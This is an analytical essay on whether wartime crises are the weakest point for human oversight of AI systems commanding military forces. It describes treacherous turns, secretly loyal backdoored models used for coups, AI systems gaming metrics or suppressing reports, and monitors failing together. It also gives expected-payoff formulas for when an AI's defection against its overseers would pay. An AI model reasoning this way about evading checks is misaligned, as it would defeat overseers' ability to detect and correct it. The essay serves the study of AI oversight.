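# Wartime Crises and Human Oversight of AI Commanders

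## What an AI commander is and what overseeing one requires

An AI commander is an AI system that issues military plans or orders which people and machines carry out by default. A government can create one deliberately by giving a system formal authority over forces. It can also end up with one gradually, if the officers who should review a system's proposals come to approve them routinely. Nobody has publicly identified a system that holds such authority today, though armed forces already use AI to find targets and draft plans.

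An AI commander's aims might differ from those of the people it serves. Some argue that if they did, a wartime crisis would be when humans were least able to notice that it had turned against them and to reverse what it had done. Its overseers would face time pressure, secrecy, degraded communications and the stakes of losing all at once. Others see the greater danger in peacetime or in ordinary human error, and some think wartime oversight would still work. Comparing these views requires defining terms carefully, because people use "AI command" for several quite different arrangements.

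### From advice to command

A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends while a human formally decides. Examples include programs that flag likely missile launchers on a map and programs that propose which aircraft should attack them. US commanders describe their current tools this way. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said during the Iran war that AI lets his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds and that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of force, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

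Such a tool can become a commander in practice without any change to its software. An officer who receives 20 proposals a day, reads the intelligence behind each and sends four back is still making the decisions. If the same officer receives 400 and passes them all, the machine's plans take effect unless something unusual happens, even though the rules are the same. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a similar case from the early Gaza war, first reported by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, in which Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for targets picked by a system called Lavender, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time. Lavender picked targets but did not run a campaign, so it did at most part of an AI commander's job.

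A low rejection rate alone proves little, because good proposals should be approved. A better test is whether the reviewer would have caught a bad one. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

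A further step is to let the AI act unless a human intervenes. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the text for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates each action, and anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An officer's inattention causes a delay under current practice, but would let the action go ahead under the new arrangement. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A government that gave an AI formal authority would go further still and order its units to obey the system within set limits, much as they obey a general.

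Replacing a human staff with an AI also removes some checks that arise without anyone designing them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an interviewee named Clark says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. He says an AI planner may weigh the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer.

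### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing an AI commander means authorising what it may do, observing what it does, judging whether that serves the intended aim, and intervening if it does not. For example, an AI commander might run the air defence of a country whose ports and power stations come under missile and drone attack every night for a month. It would move the batteries, switch radars on and off, and assign interceptors to incoming missiles.

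The cabinet authorises the AI commander to shoot down missiles and drones inside national airspace, and forbids it to fire on crewed aircraft or to strike launch sites across the border without a minister's consent. Duty officers watch the radar tracks, the launches and the number of interceptors left. Some of this information should reach them by a route the AI does not control, such as a telephone call from a battery crew who have counted their own missiles.

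On the ninth night the AI leaves a power station uncovered and holds 60 interceptors in reserve, explaining that a larger raid is coming. The officers have to judge whether this is sensible rationing, a bad forecast or the pursuit of some other aim, and they may not be able to tell even with every relevant fact on the screen. If they decide that the AI is wrong, they intervene by ordering a battery back to the power station or telling the crews to disregard the AI and fire on local command. Intervening works only if the order arrives before the missiles do and the crews still know how to fight without the AI.

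Official American language covers these tasks unevenly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This covers observing and intervening, but it doesn't examine how to judge whether correction is needed, which was the whole difficulty on the ninth night. The memorandum also uses "steerability" to mean shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, but success at that would make judging less necessary without making it any easier.

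### Five wartime conditions

Urgency is pressure to act. Decision time is compressed when the time between a warning or proposal and the deadline for acting is too short for careful checking. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. After a raid that kills 200 people, a government may feel intense pressure to retaliate and still have a week to study the options. A crew in a training exercise may have 40 seconds to classify a radar track, even though a mistake would harm no one.

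Compressed time can make it impossible to check an AI's output. A missile that radar detects 300 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre per second, will land in five minutes. If the crew must fire by the third minute and a proper check of the AI's classification takes ten minutes, they can't finish it, however calm they are. Urgency affects whether people are willing to check, so a rule that forces a pause may help against it. Such a rule is useless against compressed time, and overseers instead need faster checks or decisions prepared in advance. Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as a place where AI has already cut decision times from hours to minutes.

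Secrecy limits who may know what the AI is doing, so fewer people can notice if it behaves oddly. Degraded communications are the delays, gaps and false messages that follow when an enemy jams signals or destroys relays. Most of today's drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and drift off course or crash without it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Washington think tank CSIS. That gives armed forces a strong reason to want machines that can operate without the link. It is also a reason for pre-delegation, in which a superior grants authority in advance for use if contact fails or time runs out.

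The last condition is the stakes of losing, which mostly affect intervention. An officer who switches off a loyal AI during a raid may lose a city. The greater the possible loss, the more evidence of disloyalty the officer will want before switching the AI off.

### Misalignment, defection and the treacherous turn

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its overseers intend. Defection is the narrower case in which an AI commander knowingly acts against its overseers' aims. An air-defence system that wastes interceptors on decoys because it mistakes them for missiles has made an error. If it recognises the decoys and fires anyway to empty the magazines, it has defected. A misaligned system might never defect, because it never finds an occasion worth the risk.

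In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named one pattern of AI defection the "treacherous turn". A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it grows more capable, but once it is strong enough it strikes "without warning or provocation". In the military part of his story, battlefield robots aim more precisely and cause less collateral damage over the years, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment, find its behaviour excellent and let it out.

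Bostrom warns against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might let its makers shut it down, or malfunction in some reassuring way, so that they place more trust in a successor with similar goals. An AI also need not plan the turn from the start. One with the goal of pleasing its sponsor may behave well for years, until it becomes clever enough to meet that goal in a way the sponsor would never have wanted. An air-defence AI with the goal of keeping reported hits low could similarly discover that it can suppress the reports.

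Good conduct under supervision is weak evidence against all this, for a reason that a little probability makes plain. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only so far as it is likelier under the first:

odds of loyal to patient-disloyal, afterwards = odds beforehand × P(good conduct | loyal) ÷ P(good conduct | patient-disloyal)

A disloyal system that is waiting to misbehave acts much like a loyal one under supervision, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and good behavior hardly changes the odds that a system is loyal. Suppose the overseers start out 90% confident that a system is loyal, with a 5% chance that it is disloyal and would misbehave at once and a 5% chance that it is disloyal and would wait. A year of good behavior rules out the first kind of disloyal system, which raises their confidence in loyalty to 90/95, or about 95%. Further years of good behavior don't raise it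 any more.

This holds only for a system that never slips up and can tell when supervision is effective. A test that the system mistakes for a real opportunity would distinguish the two kinds, and inspecting its internal workings might too. In Bostrom's version, the AI also waits until it has grown strong. In a war, the AI could gain the advantage without changing, because its overseers have become weaker.

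### What "weakest point" means

The weakest point is the moment when a defection has the lowest chance of being both noticed and reversed in time, that is, before the damage becomes permanent. For a defection at moment *t* that chance is a product:

P(noticed in time at *t*) × P(reversed in time at *t*, given that someone noticed)

The claim about war is that the chance of noticing a defection, multiplied by the chance of then reversing it, is smallest in a crisis. Evidence that crises are bad for oversight cannot establish this alone, because oversight could be worse at other times. To use invented figures, overseers in a quiet week might notice a defection with probability 0.6 and then reverse it with probability 0.9, which gives 0.54. On the worst night of the war, the figures might be 0.3 and 0.4, which gives 0.12. But if the AI had quietly skewed the defence plan two years earlier, the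 chance of noticing might have been 0.1 and the chance of reversing it 0.9, which gives 0.09. Oversight would then be weakest in peacetime, even though it is also poor in the crisis.

The definition also does not account for how likely an AI is to defect at a given moment or how much harm it would do, so a moment can be the weakest point even if no AI would choose to defect then.

### AI and the chain of command in late 2026

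The Pentagon says publicly that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The technology is consistent with a limited role for AI. The main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, became a formal program of record in March 2026. Bondar and Mande describe it as a tool for intelligence and targeting, rather than software that plans missions and directs thousands of unmanned vehicles in real time. They expect that kind of software to eventually make decisions autonomously, from detecting a target to attacking it.

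The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 text requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the directive put most proposals for autonomous weapons through a rigorous senior review. Contrary to a common belief, it did not ban the weapons or require a human in the loop.

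Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. It is unclear whether a new version exists. Military Times still cited the 2023 version in its report on the 16 September hearing.

The directive does not clearly cover AI commanders. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An AI that fires interceptors by itself meets that description, but one that tells human crews where to park their batteries does not, even though their placement may determine which city goes undefended. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include software that commands weapons and directs the force. Their wording still requires the system to act without further human intervention, so a system whose proposals an officer approves 400 times a day could fall outside it.

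The June memorandum contains a firmer obstacle to giving an AI formal authority. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". If "individuals" has its ordinary meaning, an AI cannot be part of that chain, and its orders would have to count as some officer's orders. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially alter an AI system on which forces depend. This is meant to protect troops from losing a tool in mid-war, but it would also prevent the maker of a misbehaving model from intervening without government approval.

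Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a designated human commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, and would require the Pentagon to record how it selected targets. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a compromise version of that bill in mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress does not finish it by 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. There is a little more agreement on nuclear weapons. The United States and China stated jointly in 2024 that AI should not have authority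 to launch them.

A human officer, not an AI, will lead the new US Autonomous Warfare Command, despite its name. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that will spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). By the end of November the Pentagon had approved its mission to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces in large numbers. Officials planned to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

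Sources disagree about whether creating the command requires legislation. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, holds that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that its special budget and acquisition powers may need legislation. The command matters here mainly because it would greatly increase the number of machines that some later system might direct.

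Two other developments come closer to an AI commander. David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, has forecast AI staff officers by 2030. Staff officers prepare plans for someone else to approve, so he appears to be forecasting decision support, and how much authority the AI had would depend on how the commander reviewed its plans. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that a military college in China was testing an "AI commander" in simulated war games. No public evidence since then shows it commanding real forces.

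## The case that a war crisis is the weakest point

The argument goes back at least to Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led OpenAI's language-model alignment team, describes a society that has handed much of its work, including law enforcement and soldiering, to many AI systems. Some of them seek influence for its own sake. He thinks training could produce such systems by accident, because a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well. As long as people could still correct them, these systems would make themselves useful and look harmless, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

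### Recovery fails first in a crisis

In Christiano's account, the incentives of these systems change once society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. He expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to come in a period of "heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The crisis would be the first time recovery was impossible, and it would also trigger the failures. A few systems misbehave in response to the shock and make it worse, which pushes other systems into conditions unlike their training. Those systems start to fail too, while frightened people also make mistakes.

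A country that is automating would tend to first lose its ability to recover from a mass failure of its AI during a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its capacity to recover starts at 100 points and drops by five points a year as it automates. In peacetime, the capacity reaches zero after 20 years. If a war temporarily removes 30 points, any war from year 14 onwards brings it to zero at once. Because automation reduces the capacity slowly and a shock cuts it suddenly, the country will probably reach zero during a shock, provided shocks are frequent enough. If no shock occurs between years 14 and 20, it reaches zero in peacetime.

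After year 20 the country could not recover in any week, with or without a war. Christiano's reasoning is therefore about when humans *first* lose the ability to recover, which is narrower than a claim about when oversight is weakest. It is also more about reversing a failure than noticing one, since the catastrophe he describes involves a great deal of visible destruction. But he also sketches a quieter version, in which military leaders find that an order has been ignored and run into the same problem when they try to respond. He adds that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

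Christiano came closer to the case of an AI commander in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He imagined AI systems running a military whose human members could no longer defend the country without them. With an invading army to fight, he said, "you can't just be like, we're going to turn off the robots now". An AI might stop humans from switching it off, or humans might be able to switch it off only by doing enormous harm to themselves. He expected the second problem to arise much sooner. In that situation, a defecting AI commander would not need to control its own off switch, because switching it off would leave the country undefended against the enemy's army.

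Christiano doesn't think keeping AI out of war would remove the danger. An AI that escaped human control would not be bound by countries' restraint, and its advantage over the countries that held back would grow as AI improved.

### Hastier deployment and riskier permissions

Christiano's scenario starts with armed forces that already depend on AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask how a war might create that dependence. They study conflicts other than wars between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. They hypothesize that these conflicts increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI, which they consider the most speculative of their three hypotheses. For the other two, they break the risk into factors and judge which way each would move, but here they only trace possible causes because they think even a rough model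 would give false precision.

Kempkey and her co-authors suggest that war leads to hastier deployment. Delay is more dangerous during fighting, so a government may settle for a less safe system if the safer one is slower, less capable or less autonomous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a perceived threat is enough to create this pressure, and that those offering the AI may have exaggerated the threat. But Kempkey and her co-authors also give reasons to expect the opposite. Leaders might be warier of unpredictable systems in wartime because a failure at the front can be disastrous, and safer systems may perform almost as well. They are also unsure whether these wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI would create.

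Kempkey and colleagues' next hypothesis is about affordances, their term for the information an AI can reach, the commands it can issue and the actions it can take without approval. A misaligned system with more of these can learn more about its situation and do more harm before anyone reviews its actions. They think the case is strongest for fragile states in long wars, because these states run short of officials and officers and use AI to fill the gaps. The hypothesis presumably applies less to a country with a large professional staff. AI might also strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption, and humans might keep the power to override the AI.

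The last hypothesis is that war weakens supervision. Monitors may lack reliable information from a war zone. If they do see something go wrong, they may be unable to trace it to an AI. Even if they can, there may be nobody with the jurisdiction, physical access or security needed to inspect the system or shut it down. Failures can also arise from interactions between several AI systems, which a person watching only one of them would miss. However, satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public sources could make war zones easier to observe than they used to be.

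All of this assumes that smaller powers and armed groups obtain very capable AI. The supervision problems also mainly affect outsiders trying to monitor someone else's war. An AI commander's own overseers would have legal authority over it and could often enter the building where it runs, so their main difficulty would more likely be working out whether the AI had caused a failure.

### Behaviour that only war brings out

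*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a reason to expect more misaligned behaviour in wartime even if nobody lowers safety standards. A system can learn the wrong aim and still pass every test, as long as the right aim calls for the same actions. In the paper's example, an AI was trained on obstacle courses that always had a coin at the right-hand end, and it appeared to have learned to fetch the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right-hand end.

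An air-defence AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers train it on simulated raids that each last one night and score it by how few missiles get through. In training, limiting hits that night and limiting them over the whole war require the same actions, because each simulation ends after one night. In a real campaign of 30 nights, the two aims conflict by the second night, and an AI that learned the short-term aim will use up interceptors that the country needs later.

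CNAS argues that war is especially likely to produce such situations, since it is full of friction, deception and rapid change, and enemies will try to disrupt the AI. It adds that training data contains many stories of military AI turning on its operators, which might make that behaviour more likely. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but armed forces need systems that will keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force when authorised. Such systems would also be harder to oversee, because overseers could no longer treat every deception as a warning sign.

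The evidence for this is thin, and CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. An AI that wastes interceptors in this way is misaligned but may not be defecting. A war could also bring out a flaw that years of exercises had missed, making it easier to notice.

The argument is stronger if novelty affects the overseers too. Officers learn what a sensible plan looks like from exercises and earlier battles. In a new kind of battle, they have no normal behaviour to compare the AI's with, so an aim that would look strange in an exercise can pass for a clever response to a strange situation.

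### What each condition damages

Each of the five wartime conditions makes at least one of the four tasks of oversight harder.

| Condition | Task it damages most | How |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Authorising | Officials widen the AI's permissions or skip reviews to save time |
| Compressed decision time | Judging | The deadline passes before anyone can check a proposal properly |
| Secrecy | Observing | Fewer people see the AI's plans and results, and hardly any of them are outsiders |
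| Degraded communications | Observing and intervening | Reports come late or false, and orders to stop may never arrive |
| Stakes of losing | Intervening | Switching off a loyal AI could lose a city, so officers wait for stronger evidence |

Under American rules, urgency can affect how autonomous weapons are authorised. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before use. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews at the request of a single senior official, though the directive's separate testing requirements still apply. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles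 and drones, where operators have the least time to think.

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, which suggests that there was little to waive then. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Lawmakers could therefore learn of a waiver only after a month-long air campaign had ended.

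The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to finish legal reviews generally within 10 days. Officials who refuse a request must record their reasons and send them to a joint task force. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for operating the weapons, and the weapons are not AI commanders. But it shows how urgency can put the burden of explanation on the person who wants to stop. The memorandum was meant to protect American airspace, so officials will evidently shorten reviews even without a war crisis.

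Supporters of the argument can cite targeting in recent wars as evidence that a war crisis shortens the time for decisions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) refers to reports that officers approved an AI system's outputs in as little as 20 seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. The paper lists a culture that rewards speed among the causes of failed oversight.

### How the conditions reinforce one another

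In peacetime, reviewers can make up for one another's limitations. An auditor outside the command can't stop a launch, but she can spend six weeks comparing the AI's stated reasons with its actions. A duty officer doesn't have time for that, but he can question a strange order immediately. In a war crisis, secrecy keeps the auditor from seeing the records, and short deadlines leave the officer no time to question orders. Neither can then catch a defection, though one of them still could if there were only secrecy or only short deadlines.

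Urgency and degraded communications are both reasons to grant an AI broad authority in advance, which is called pre-delegation. When the link fails, the AI then has its widest powers at the time its overseers can see the least.

High stakes are particularly damaging when evidence is poor. Suppose an officer sees the AI do something odd and has to decide whether to switch it off. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is disloyal, *D* the harm from leaving a disloyal AI in command, and *C* the harm from removing a loyal one. Switching it off is the better choice when

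*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or in other words when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

In this illustration, the officer starts out 5% confident that the AI is disloyal. In peacetime, a disloyal AI would be ten times as likely as a loyal one to behave in this odd way, so the officer's suspicion rises to about 34%. In war, enemy jamming could also explain the behaviour. If that makes a disloyal AI only three times as likely as a loyal one to behave this way, suspicion rises to just 14%. With *D* at 9 and *C* at 1, the officer should switch the AI off if suspicion exceeds 10%. If war triples *C*, the threshold rises to 25%.

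| | Peacetime stakes (threshold 10%) | Wartime stakes (threshold 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence (suspicion 34%) | Switch off | Switch off |
| Blurred evidence (suspicion 14%) | Switch off | Leave on |

Higher stakes and poorer evidence together justify leaving the AI on in this example, but neither would alone. The result depends on *C* growing faster than *D*. A disloyal commander can also do more harm in war, and if *D* triples too, the threshold falls back to 10% and the officer should switch the AI off.

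Haste has defeated more than one safeguard before. Kempkey and colleagues recount the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that when the US Air Force rushed Minuteman nuclear missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base during the Cold War, only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks. A single crew could have launched them without authorisation. The crew did not launch, and the danger came from people rather than software. Still, the officers responsible gave up protection against an unauthorised launch to be ready for an authorised one, and a government that rushed an AI commander into service could make the same trade.

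Kempkey and colleagues also warn that causal pathways that reinforce each other have a larger total effect than separate estimates suggest, and that an analyst can count the same effect twice when pathways share a cause. This applies equally to the five conditions. Urgency and compressed decision time, for example, often come from the same incoming raid, so treating them as independent may overstate the harm to oversight.

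### Common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when a single event disables several safeguards at once. For example, a flood can disable all three of a power plant's backup pumps if they are in the same room. The safeguards around an AI commander could have a similar weakness.

Suppose there are five of them: a duty officer who reads its proposals, battery crews who count their own missiles, an auditor who examines the logs, an allied liaison officer with a separate radar picture, and another AI model that looks for anomalies. If each has a 50% chance of catching a defection and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is

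1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%.

If the strain of war cuts each check to 20%, the figure becomes

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2%.

Now add a 30% chance that one shared condition, such as a jamming attack that cuts every link to the command post, disables all five. The chance of catching the defection falls to

0.7 × 67.2% = 47%.

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate how much the total depends on the checks being independent. If every check had stayed at 50%, the shared condition alone would have cut the total from 96.9% to 67.8%, nearly the same drop as weakening every check from 50% to 20% would cause.

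Adding checks of the same kind can't raise the total above 70%, because the shared condition has a 30% chance of disabling them all. A sixth check at 20%, exposed to the same jamming, would raise the 47% to about 52%. If the sixth check were instead at 50% and jamming could not affect it, such as a courier who drives between the batteries, the total would rise to about 74%.

Even with every link intact, the checks might share a weakness. If the model that looks for anomalies comes from the same family as the AI commander, it may have learned the same wrong aim and flag nothing. CNAS warns that a dominant model could become a single point of failure for this reason, and recommends that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers. It also recommends giving outside experts security clearances in advance so the government can call them in during a crisis,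 which would let some outside review continue despite the secrecy.

These percentages are only the chance that overseers notice a defection. If they could then reverse it 90% of the time in peace and 40% of the time in war, the chance of both noticing and reversing it would fall from about 87% in peace to 19% in war.

### When defection would pay

A low chance of noticing and reversing a defection is dangerous with any misaligned AI, but especially with one that chooses its moment. Suppose an AI gains *G* if its defection succeeds and loses *L* if its overseers catch it, where "catch" means that they notice and reverse the defection in time. If *p* is the chance that they catch it, defection has a positive expected payoff when

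(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* > 0, or in other words when *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is three times *L*, the threshold is 75%. This assumes, for simplicity, that overseers can reverse whatever they notice. An AI facing the five peacetime checks, which have a 96.9% chance of catching it, would then do better to cooperate. Merely weakening the checks lowers that chance to 67.2%, and the AI would do better to defect. If *G* equals *L*, the threshold is 50%. The AI would then still do better to cooperate at 67.2%, but a common-cause failure lowers the chance to 47%, and it would do better to defect. In Christiano's limiting case, where recovery is impossible, *p* is zero and any gain is enough to favor defection.

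This formula gives cooperation a payoff of zero, which is often unrealistic. A commander that seems loyal keeps its position and might get a better chance to defect later. If continued cooperation is worth *V* to the AI, the threshold drops to (*G* − *V*) / (*G* + *L*). With *G* at 3, *L* at 1 and *V* at 2, the threshold is 25%, so a 47% chance of capture would deter the AI. War can change the other terms too. An AI commander may gain a great deal by defecting when a whole army obeys it, but much less if the enemy then wins and destroys its data centres.

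The calculation also assumes that the AI can estimate *p*. An AI cut off from its headquarters by jamming may not know whether anyone is watching, and overseers could use that uncertainty to deter it.

### What the argument has to assume

The argument assumes that some government lets an AI plan or command without close human checks, either before the crisis or early in it. No AI is publicly known to have that role. CNAS sees growing pressure to relax limits on what AI systems can access, since a planning tool is more useful when connected to command systems. It also quotes the Pentagon's claim, in its January 2026 AI strategy, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This makes the assumption plausible for the United States, but it also shows that the preference for speed is already policy without a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms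 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will keep replacing human operators with faster and cheaper AI until operations are too opaque for meaningful oversight. If that is right, much of the damage to oversight would come before a war.

Oversight could be weakest in a crisis even if the AI were loyal, so misalignment affects only whether that weakness would do any harm. The strategic version also requires an AI that knows its aims differ from its overseers', recognises the crisis as an opportunity and has held back until then. The CNAS version doesn't require the AI to have held back, because an aim it learned years earlier might lead to misbehaviour only when war creates the right circumstances.

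Another assumption is that the five conditions arrive together and disable the same checks. That is reasonable for the opening hours of a missile war, but less so for the third year of a war of attrition, when staffs have had time to rebuild links and learn the AI's habits. The Malmstrom alert shows that haste can weaken several safeguards at once, but one case isn't enough to establish whether the right figure for a shared failure is 30% or 3%. At 3%, the five weakened checks would still catch 65% of defections.

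The least supported assumption is that oversight would work better in peacetime. Christiano, Kempkey and colleagues, and CNAS all give reasons why oversight might get worse in war, but none of them measures how well peacetime oversight would work against a patient, careful AI. The 96.9% figure depends on each peacetime check having a 50% chance of catching a defection. If the AI quietly skewed the defence plan, the chance might be closer to 2% per check, and all five checks together would then catch it less than 10% of the time.

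## The case that the greater danger lies before the war or in human error

If each peacetime check had only a 2% chance of catching an AI that was waiting to betray its government, the government could lose control of its forces long before a war and not find out. Some writers believe the main danger lies in the years before a war, when people train AI systems, buy them and come to depend on them. Others worry more about soldiers trusting a machine that is wrong, which they think is more likely than betrayal and has already happened. Both groups can accept that a crisis makes oversight worse.

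### The order that nobody carries out

Christiano's *What failure looks like* links an unrecoverable catastrophe to a period of heightened vulnerability, but it also describes a loss of control "without any overt catastrophe". As a state automates its police, bureaucracy and armed forces, human control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day the leaders discover that they still hold office but no longer control these institutions. The first sign might be a military order that nobody carries out, and attempts to enforce it could fail too.

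The order an AI ignores needn't be important. Suppose a defence minister tells the air-defence AI to move two batteries for an anniversary parade, and it leaves them where they are. She tells her staff to move them by hand, but the trained crews retired years ago and the launchers take instructions only from the AI's network. She probably lost control when the last crew retired, so she can't fix the problem even though she has found it in peacetime.

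Christiano explains how institutions could get this far without noticing. An AI that seeks influence can offer sensible policy advice so that people consult it more widely. Screening may not help, because if officials give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain it. Suppressing influence-seeking systems also requires understanding some things better than they do. Once they can outthink people, other AI systems have to do the monitoring, and those are shaped by the same pressures. Christiano also argues that correcting small failures quickly has a downside, because society may never get the warning that a medium-sized failure would provide.

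Christiano thinks people could also lose control when AI systems pursue whatever can be measured. A system told to reduce complaints about the police may hide police failures and suppress complaints. A military system might raise readiness scores by scheduling inspections only for units that will pass. Some states might slow their use of AI, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

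Christiano doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is. It also requires the option of falling back on humans to have disappeared almost everywhere, and a force whose crews can fire on a telephoned order still has that option.

### Loyalties that pass the tests

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a more deliberate route. In one scenario, the head of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems and, without telling any human, orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and the armed forces eventually buy one of them. It passes its security tests, goes into service and later carries out a coup for him. It wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep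 other forces from intervening.

Auditors might miss the loyalty because the company has better AI than they do, or because the company won't let them examine the model's internal workings and training data. If one company were far ahead of the rest, it could be both the military's main supplier and the only organisation competent to vet its own product.

Forethought doesn't claim that anyone could do this with the AI of April 2025, when it published the report. It judged that deception by AI systems was still basic and easy to discover, and that planting a secret loyalty would take a great deal of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. It expects the chance that colleagues would notice to fall as AI replaces more of the people doing AI research, though it concedes that detection methods will also improve.

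A secretly loyal AI commander would be misaligned, and its coup would be a defection. But a human would choose when it happened, perhaps for political reasons that have little to do with how well anyone is watching the AI. Forethought also considers plotters who wrongly believe their AI is loyal to them. The AI might help them win power and then take it from them.

### The last chance to prevent a defection

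Both accounts depend on the difference between when a defection happens and when someone could last have prevented it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who would similarly focus on the time when people can still act on climate change, because its effects arrive late.

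In one possible timeline, developers finish training an air-defence AI in 2030, and it has a hidden loyalty. Auditors examine it for six weeks in 2031 and find nothing. The last crews who can fight without it retire in 2035. War breaks out in 2038, and the AI defects on the ninth night.

The wartime claim could be right that oversight was weakest that night in 2038, even if the best chance to prevent the disaster came years earlier. After 2035, noticing the defection sooner would have done the overseers little good, because nobody could fire the missiles without the AI. The corruption in 2030 was not itself a defection, because the AI commanded nothing then. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years. In that case, the chances to prevent the disaster would get progressively worse, with no single last chance.

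An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point applies similar reasoning to lethal decisions in general. It places the main control over a military AI "at the moment of design" and says that real-time human supervision cannot reliably rescue a badly built system. The article is fairly optimistic that a well-built system could apply doctrine and the rules of engagement consistently. However, if control depends mainly on design, hidden design flaws matter a great deal.

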